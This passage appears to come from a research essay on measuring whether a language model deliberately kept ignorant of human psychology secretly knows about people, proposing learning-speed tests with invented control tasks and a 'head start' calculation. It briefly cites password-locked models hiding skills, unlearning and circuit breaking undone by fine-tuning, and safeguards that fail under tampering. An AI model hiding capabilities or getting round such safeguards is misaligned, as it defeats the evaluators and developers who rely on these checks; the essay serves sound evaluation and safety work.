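These experiments depend on the training text containing nothing written after the cut-off date. Levine and colleagues' model had learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, because modern introductions, footnotes and wrongly dated documents had got past their filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested for such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Events became more surprising to several historical models from around their cut-off dates, as they should, but the paper warns that this isn't enough to rule out a leak. A model may also be unable to recall an event that was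 in its training text.

Books and newspapers from before 1931 contain a lot about people, so these models can't stand in for one that knows nothing about humans. They could help to check the method, however, since their training almost certainly left out programming.

### Reading what a filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models without material on dangerous pathogens. These models resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, but they could use the same information in a prompt with little trouble. To test this, the researchers had another AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert alone but easy for one who had the abstract. The models answered well with the abstract in the prompt.

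Answering from text supplied in the prompt is mostly reading comprehension, which the filter was never meant to remove. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on a subject, could suppress this ability, and the models then often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. Fine-tuning them and then supplying the abstract overcame both the filter and circuit breaking.

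A model that has never read about human psychology may still follow a textbook on persuasion if someone puts one in its prompt or if it can find one by searching the web. This is a risk for a developer who wants the model to be ignorant of people. It is less clear how well the model could apply the book, because no textbook states what a particular employee will believe after reading a particular email, whereas an abstract can state the answer to a biology question.

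### When examples of social reasoning don't help

*Social Genome* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples improve a model's understanding of social situations. Its dataset has 272 one-minute videos of people interacting and 1,486 questions about them, such as what someone was feeling or why they reacted as they did. Human annotators chose the right answer out of four 85.3% of the time and wrote down their reasoning step by step. Seven models that can process video answered the same questions after seeing 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 worked examples.

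Without examples, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 74.4% and GPT-4o 71.0%. The models' accuracy fell as the number of examples grew, except for a slight gain by GPT-4o with 16 examples. Asking models to reason step by step didn't improve accuracy either. However, the form of several models' reasoning became more like people's. They referred more often to background knowledge and used evidence from speech, gestures and so on in a more human order.

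Mathur and colleagues suggest that examples work better in mathematics and programming because those subjects have explicit rules, while social reasoning relies on unspoken ones. Another explanation is that examples help by showing a model which task it faces, and these models probably recognised the task from the question alone. Their mistakes may have come from missing a brief glance or misjudging a tone of voice, which 16 examples about other people in other videos can't correct. Some of the models could also handle only short inputs, so the examples may have left less room for the video.

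The models started with much of the knowledge they needed, so their flat accuracy curve doesn't show that they were slow to learn about people. An evaluator also has to look at the starting score, because a small gain from examples, like a small excess description length, can mean that a model had little left to learn.

### When the two counts disagree

Examples in the prompt and examples in fine-tuning should usually lead to similar conclusions when a model already has the relevant idea and only needs to apply it. Both raise the probability of something the model could already do, and a few examples are enough either way. The number needed may differ, because in fine-tuning it also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

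The comparison may be impossible for skills that take many examples to teach. A model that learns slowly might need 20,000 stories, about twice as much text as Gemini 1.5 Flash could take in one prompt. The evaluator can then report only that the model needs more examples than fit in the prompt.

If a model learns quickly from a prompt but slowly from fine-tuning, the prompt may contain the answers, as the biology abstracts did. The evaluator can test this by asking about things the prompt doesn't cover. If the model still does well, a problem with the fine-tuning procedure is the more likely explanation. In the password-locked Mistral models, five examples in the prompt brought out more of the hidden skill than fine-tuning did.

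The opposite result, slow learning from a prompt but fast learning from a little fine-tuning, is more worrying for a developer who hoped that a model was ignorant. Yi-6B showed this pattern after unlearning, because fine-tuning removed a block that examples in the prompt had left in place. A small model could show the same pattern because it is bad at learning from prompts, as Pan and colleagues' smaller models were. A control task in the prompt, such as an invented code, can separate these explanations. If the model learns the code easily from the prompt but not the stories, and then masters the stories after 20 fine-tuning examples, its difficulty was specific to learning about people, and hidden knowledge becomes much more likely.

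## How would an evaluator test a model meant to know nothing about people?

Nobody appears to have run a learning-speed test on such a model, but an evaluator could build one mostly from steps researchers already use on other subjects. Published studies have compared a restricted model with an otherwise identical unrestricted one, trained on a range of data sizes, tuned the learning rate and repeated runs. The remaining steps are proposals: a control task about invented beings, a head-start calculation that combines the results, and a pass mark based on how the developer will use the system.

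The closest precedent is the search for hidden behaviours by Kane and colleagues, which compared learning speeds across both models and tasks. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, while two models from other developers do not. When all three were trained on distressed answers, Gemma needed a smaller share of its trainable weights to learn the behaviour than the other two. Gemma also needed a smaller share for distress than for two behaviours it had no reason to have, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. A test for knowledge of people needs both comparisons, one to check whether the task is easy for every model and the other to check whether the model learns every task quickly.

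### Choosing the skill and the target

Tracking people's false beliefs is a sensible first skill to test. Each question has one right answer, so a program can grade thousands of answers, and a model can hardly deceive people without some idea of what they believe. Persuasion may matter more, but grading it takes real or simulated people.

Trott and colleagues' 192 passages are a good pattern for the stories, but according to *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, they come from only 12 templates, so each has 16 versions. A model trained on some versions of the wine story will recognise the garage and the fridge in the others. The evaluator should therefore write many more templates, keep whole templates out of training, and use new stories that can't have been in any model's training text.

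*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) warns that a model can pass false-belief questions by assuming the character will make a mistake. Stories in which the character sees the object being moved expose this. The paper also pairs each belief question with a comprehension question, such as where the wine in the story is now. A restricted model that can't answer the comprehension question hasn't followed the story, so its failure on the belief question reveals little about its knowledge of people.

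Next the evaluator sets a target accuracy, such as 90%, and counts the examples each model needs to reach it. Whitney and colleagues showed that comparing scores at a fixed amount of data can rank models in the wrong order.

A single target may not suit both tasks. If a model trained on every available example reaches 96% on stories about people but only 86% on the control task, it can never reach a 90% target on the control. Kane and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by dividing each score by the one the model reached when all its trainable weights could change. An evaluator could set each target 80% of the way from guessing to the model's best score. With two possible answers, that gives 87% for the stories and 79% for the control. The evaluator should also report the best scores, because a model that can barely learn a task will very quickly get 80% of the way to its low best score.

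The evaluator should write all of this down before seeing any results. For one of their experiments, Kane and colleagues registered in advance how they would choose which models to test.

### The models to compare

The test uses the restricted model, its unrestricted twin and an untrained network of the same design. The untrained network is mainly a check on the questions. It has to learn English as well as the skill, so if it reaches the target after a few thousand stories, the questions almost certainly contain a shortcut.

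Most developers can afford only one twin of a large model, and that twin may be unusual. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed at it completely, depending on their random starting weights. Larger models succeeded more often. A twin with unlucky starting weights would learn about people slowly, so the restricted model would seem to know more than it does. Repeating the fine-tuning can't reveal the problem, because every repeat starts from the same twin.

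A safeguard that takes less compute is to train several pairs of small models from different starting weights and see how much the twins vary. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models at several sizes, which is a partial precedent. The evaluator also has to match the restricted model and its twin on general competence.

### A control task about invented beings

The control task shows whether a model simply learns quickly. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used an earlier version, with random labels, to test whether a classifier's high score came from a model's features or from the classifier's own ability to learn.

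One classifier scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. A simpler classifier scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The simpler classifier was much worse at memorising random labels, so its score on the real labels is better evidence about the features. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the real and random scores selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, still presents it as a check on such classifiers.

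The control for a false-belief task needs a rule about as complicated as the false-belief rule and absent from all training text. Random answers would make a poor control because a model can only memorise them one at a time, whereas a single rule covers every false-belief story. Almost any model would learn that rule from fewer examples than it would need for random answers, whether or not it knew anything about people.

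An evaluator could describe an invented machine called a velk, which fetches stones and has one memory slot. If a stone moves while a lamp is blue, the velk stores the stone's new place. If the stone moves while the lamp is white, the slot doesn't change. When someone sends the velk for the stone, it goes to the place in its slot.

A question might read: "While the lamp is blue, a crane puts the stone in the shed. The lamp turns white, and the crane moves the stone to the pit. Where does the velk go?" The answer is the shed. In the paired version, the lamp stays blue and the answer is the pit. The slot corresponds to David's belief about the wine, and the lamp corresponds to his being in the room. As with the stories about people, the model sees only questions and answers and has to work out the rule.

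The evaluator also needs to know that the two tasks are equally easy to read. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) uses invented worlds, which are small programs with hidden rules, and requires that an agent that knows the rules be able to succeed, so that a failure points to missing knowledge. Each world comes with a solver, a program that can complete any version of it, and a note that states the rules in at most 300 characters. An evaluator could put a similar note in the prompt for each task. If the restricted model then answers both kinds of question well, it needed examples because it didn't know the rules. If it still struggles with velks, the wording is too hard.

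*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) suggests a way to keep the two rules equally complicated. It represents a theory of how minds work as a small formal language that a computer can run. Removing one rule from the language leaves a simpler theory that can't represent false beliefs, somewhat like a three-year-old's. An evaluator could write the human rule and the velk rule in the same language, change only what makes the stored place update, and use the program to calculate the right answers.

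The rule for velks should neither resemble human behaviour too closely nor contradict it. If velks behave too much like people, any knowledge of people that leaked into the restricted model will speed up both tasks, and comparing them will hide the leak, so the rule uses a lamp rather than whether the velk is watching. If the rule contradicts human behaviour, the twin may fall back on what it knows of the real world and learn the control slowly, which would exaggerate how much its reading about people had helped it. *Absurd World* (2026) tests whether models fall back in this way or follow the stated rules, by keeping the logic of simple puzzles fixed and inverting the rules of the world.

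Even random controls can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method for extracting grammatical information scored 74.5% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method by that measure, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper attributes the misleading result to the assumption that a model can contain nothing useful for a random task. Evaluators should therefore write several controls with different rules, including at least one without agents, such as a puzzle about valves and pipes. If a model learns one control far faster than the others, that control probably overlaps with something the model knows.

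### Sizes, learning rates and repeats

Thirteen training sizes, doubling from 5 examples to 20,480, would cover both very quick and very slow learners. The sizes double because the difference between 10 and 20 examples matters about as much as the difference between 1,000 and 2,000. Doubling also keeps compute low, since all the smaller sizes together contain fewer examples than the largest. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) used a similar scale that started at 10 examples, with four runs at each size.

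A model will usually reach the target score between two of the tested training-set sizes. Plantinga and colleagues tested their speech models every 100 steps and estimated the crossing point by drawing a straight line between the two nearest results. The same method works on a logarithmic scale when each test doubles the number of examples. If a model scores 86% after 320 examples and 92% after 640, the line crosses 90% two thirds of the way through that doubling, at about 508 examples.

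Every run must start from a fresh copy of the model, because fine-tuning on stories about people gives a model the knowledge its developer worked to keep out. The evaluator should lock the original and delete the copies afterwards. The evaluator should also keep questions, answers and logs out of any text the developer might use for later training. These precautions are a proposal based on what the test does.

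The learning rate needs tuning separately for each model and task, because a poor choice can make a model seem to know less than it does. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which compares methods of building language models, tried eight learning rates for each method at the smallest model size, each double the last. This would have taken too much compute at the largest size, so the paper estimated the best rate there from the pattern at four smaller sizes. An evaluator could use smaller versions of a very large restricted model to estimate its best rate in the same way.

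The evaluator should also tune the restricted model's training at least as carefully as its twin's, since the restricted model's developer benefits if it appears to learn slowly. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried five or six learning rates for a rival method, in case the learning rate was the only reason it had done worse, and compared every result with a single run of its own method. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the evaluator should extend the range.

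*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which studied programs that learn to choose actions, found that the choice of settings caused more variation than random chance across all the settings tried, but about the same amount among the best quarter. This suggests tuning the settings first and repeating runs once the settings are good. The evaluator should choose the settings using one group of questions and measure the final counts on another, because luck in the first group will make the chosen settings look better than they are.

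Three repeats are common, but more are better. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) compared lists of the 100 best candidates with a reference list based on 100 random seeds (the numbers that determine the randomness in a run). A list based on one seed missed 41 of the reference candidates, and a list based on ten missed 25. Even a second list based on 100 seeds missed 17, so ten seeds came fairly close to the best result anyone could expect.

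The main test takes 520 runs, with ten repeats for each combination of two trained models, two tasks and 13 sizes. That is feasible for small models. Kane and colleagues made 993 short fine-tuning runs on models with eight billion weights in about 291 hours of processor time.

### Calculating the head start

The head start is the number of times the control count has to halve to reach the human count:

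*H* = log₂(*N*(control) ÷ *N*(human))

Suppose a model needs 800 examples to learn about velks and 100 to learn about people. The ratio is 8, so the model has a head start of 3 doublings on people. Dividing one count by the other cancels any difference in general learning speed that affects both tasks equally.

| | Examples, human task | Examples, control task | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | 400 | 500 | 0.3 doublings |
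| Unrestricted twin | 10 | 300 | 4.9 doublings |
| Untrained network | more than 20,480 | more than 20,480 | unknown |

The twin learns about people 30 times faster than about velks, compared with 1.25 times faster for the restricted model. On a log scale, the restricted model's head start is about 7% of its twin's. The untrained network never reaches the target, so the stories have no easy shortcut.

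The restricted model needs 40 times as many examples as the twin on the human task, a gap of 5.3 doublings. The twin is also faster with velks, by 0.7 doublings, which probably reflects general ability. The remaining 4.6 doublings are specific to people.

Learning speed doesn't rise in proportion to knowledge, so the 7% doesn't mean that the restricted model has 7% of its twin's knowledge. The 7% is also uncertain. If the repeats give each count a standard error of 0.3 doublings, the restricted model's count on the human task could plausibly be anywhere from about 270 to 600. The standard error of its head start would be about 0.4, so the true head start could be anywhere from zero to 1.2 doublings, nearly a quarter of the twin's. Four times as many repeats would halve the standard error and lower the upper limit to about 15% of the twin's head start.

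Other invented results for the restricted model, compared with the same twin, show what the control adds.

| Restricted model | Human task | Control task | Head start | Share of twin's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 400 | 500 | 0.3 | 7% |
| Knowledge of people leaked in | 40 | 500 | 3.6 | 74% |
| Strong general learner | 40 | 50 | 0.3 | 7% |
| Slow to train on everything | 4,000 | 5,000 | 0.3 | 7% |
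| Slow on everything, with a leak | 400 | 5,000 | 3.6 | 74% |
| Slow only on material about people | 4,000 | 500 | −3.0 | below zero |

The leaky model and the strong general learner both need 40 stories, so an evaluator can distinguish them only by using the control. The slow model with a leak needs 400 stories, the same as the first model, so without a control an evaluator would have wrongly concluded that it knew nothing about people.

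The negative head start in the last row probably means that training has obstructed the model's ability to learn about people, since ignorance alone should leave it about equally slow at both tasks, not eight times slower on the human one. Obstruction can also cancel out the effect of a leak. If a leak cuts the count from 500 to 40 and obstruction raises it back to 500, the head start is zero. The evaluator should therefore fine-tune a copy on unrelated text and run the test again. If the human count drops sharply while the control count barely changes, obstruction was masking a leak.

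### Wording and answer codes

How an evaluator writes the questions and answers can change the counts. In one experiment, a researcher fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge whether tweets were positive or negative. The model could already do this when asked, but the prompt told it only to "evaluate" the text, so it had to learn from 256 examples what sort of answer to give. The researcher trained three copies of the model with each of four answer codes.

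| Code for positive | Code for negative | Sorted French tweets correctly | Ever gave the opposite answer when asked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Positive | Negative | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Horizontal | Vertical | yes | no |

With every code, the model learned to sort new tweets of the same kind, and it could also do a French version of the task. But only the copies trained with sensible codes ever gave the opposite of their evaluation when instructed to. The examples contained the same information in all four cases, so the difference came from how well the codes fitted what the model had already learned.

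A model may reach the target with one code and still fail when the questions change. Sarangi and Salam found large gains on familiar benchmarks that didn't carry over to others. The evaluator should therefore test the model on new formats too, such as asking where David won't look or translating the stories. The evaluator should also repeat the whole test with several wordings and codes and report the fastest result along with the spread.

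Le Scao and Rush measured how the wording of training examples affects learning. They fine-tuned a model with 355 million weights once with a plain-language question and meaningful answer words, and once with a generic final layer and no description of the task. On a large set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the plain-language version did as well as the generic one would have with about 3,500 more examples. On a similar task with 250 examples, the advantage was equivalent to 90 more examples.

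They then replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On the large task, nearly all of the advantage remained, because the model had enough data to learn what the names stood for. On the small task, the advantage fell from 90 examples' worth to 12. Switching between sensible wordings of the question usually changed the results less than switching random seeds did.

Poor codes therefore matter most when a model needs few examples, as the twin does. If an awkward code added 80 examples to every count in the worked example, the twin would need 90 and 380, and the restricted model 480 and 580. The twin's head start would fall from 4.9 to 2.1 doublings, and the restricted model's share would rise from 7% to 13%, although neither model's knowledge had changed. Teaching every model the codes beforehand avoids most of these extra examples.

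### How the test can go wrong

Most faults leave a sign that the evaluator can look for.

| Fault | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The stories about people contain a shortcut | Both models look quick to learn about people | The untrained network reaches the target, or trained models fail altered stories |
| The invented beings are too much like people | A leak speeds up both tasks, so the head start misses it | The restricted model is much slower on a control without agents |
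| The invented rule contradicts human behaviour | The restricted model's share looks too small | The twin scores below chance on the control before training |
| The control is harder to read than the stories | Every head start looks too large | Models fail the control even with the rules in the prompt |
| The learning rate suits a model badly | That model looks slow | The best rate is at the edge of the range tried |
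| Training has obstructed the subject | A leak looks smaller or disappears | The head start is below zero, or the human count falls after unrelated training |
| The twin is unlucky | The restricted model's share looks too large | Small twins with different starting weights vary widely |
| The test stories were in the training text | A model looks quicker than it is | It learns newly written stories more slowly |

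A very high starting loss also suggests obstruction, but it can be superficial if the model merely gives the subject's vocabulary extremely low probabilities. Before comparing losses, Shilov and colleagues removed such errors by fitting one adjustment for each token. They also checked that their model's higher loss came from most biology tokens, not just a few extreme ones. An evaluator who uses code length or surplus instead of examples to threshold should do both.

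### What the evaluator should report

The results for every model should include both counts and the head start, because developers who fear theft of the weights need the counts and those who fear a leak need the head start. The main result might read: "With the best of eight learning rates and four wordings, the restricted model reached 90% on new stories after about 400 examples (range 270 to 600) and 90% on the velk task after about 500. Its twin needed 10 examples for the stories and 300 for the velk task."

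Readers of that statement also need to know how many tokens the examples contained, whether they came with explanations, and who or what graded the answers. The report should also list the settings that failed, the scores on new formats and the results for each control. It should name any skill the evaluator didn't test, because a result about false beliefs doesn't carry over to persuasion.

The evaluator should also give every model the examples in the same random orders, as Donoway and colleagues recommend, so that a lucky order doesn't favour one model.

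### Tying the pass mark to use

The developer still has to decide how many examples are enough. A natural way is to compare that number with the amount of material about people that the system will encounter in use, although no published test seems to set a pass mark this way.

At about 100 tokens each, 400 stories come to 40,000 tokens. Suppose a system designs bus routes, reads about 3,000 tokens about passengers and planners for each project, and keeps nothing between projects. It would read the equivalent of 30 stories per project, well short of 400. If the developer retrained it every month on the records of 500 projects, it would read 1.5 million tokens a month, or 37 times as many as the test needed.

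Passengers' letters probably teach less per token about false beliefs than stories with answers do. An evaluator might measure how much less by adapting a method from Shilov and colleagues, who trained ordinary models on known amounts of Spanish and recorded the loss each one reached. They could then express what any other model had learned as the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss.

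An evaluator could fine-tune copies of the restricted model on known amounts of real project records, then repeat the test. If a million tokens of records cut the human count from 400 to 100 and left the control count at 500, the head start would rise from 0.3 to 2.3 doublings. In that case, monthly retraining would teach the system a good deal about people within its first few weeks. For a system whose weights never change, the evaluator should put the records in the prompt instead, because counts from fine-tuning may not apply.

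The pass mark also needs a margin, because someone may find a faster way to teach the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best training settings separately for each model. It cites a review in which developers often reported that their safeguards withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best safeguard in outside tests withstood only several hundred. A tenfold margin is therefore modest. For the bus system without retraining, it would set the pass mark at 300 stories. The restricted model's estimate of 400 is above that, but its range extends down to 270, so the evaluator should run more repeats before passing it.
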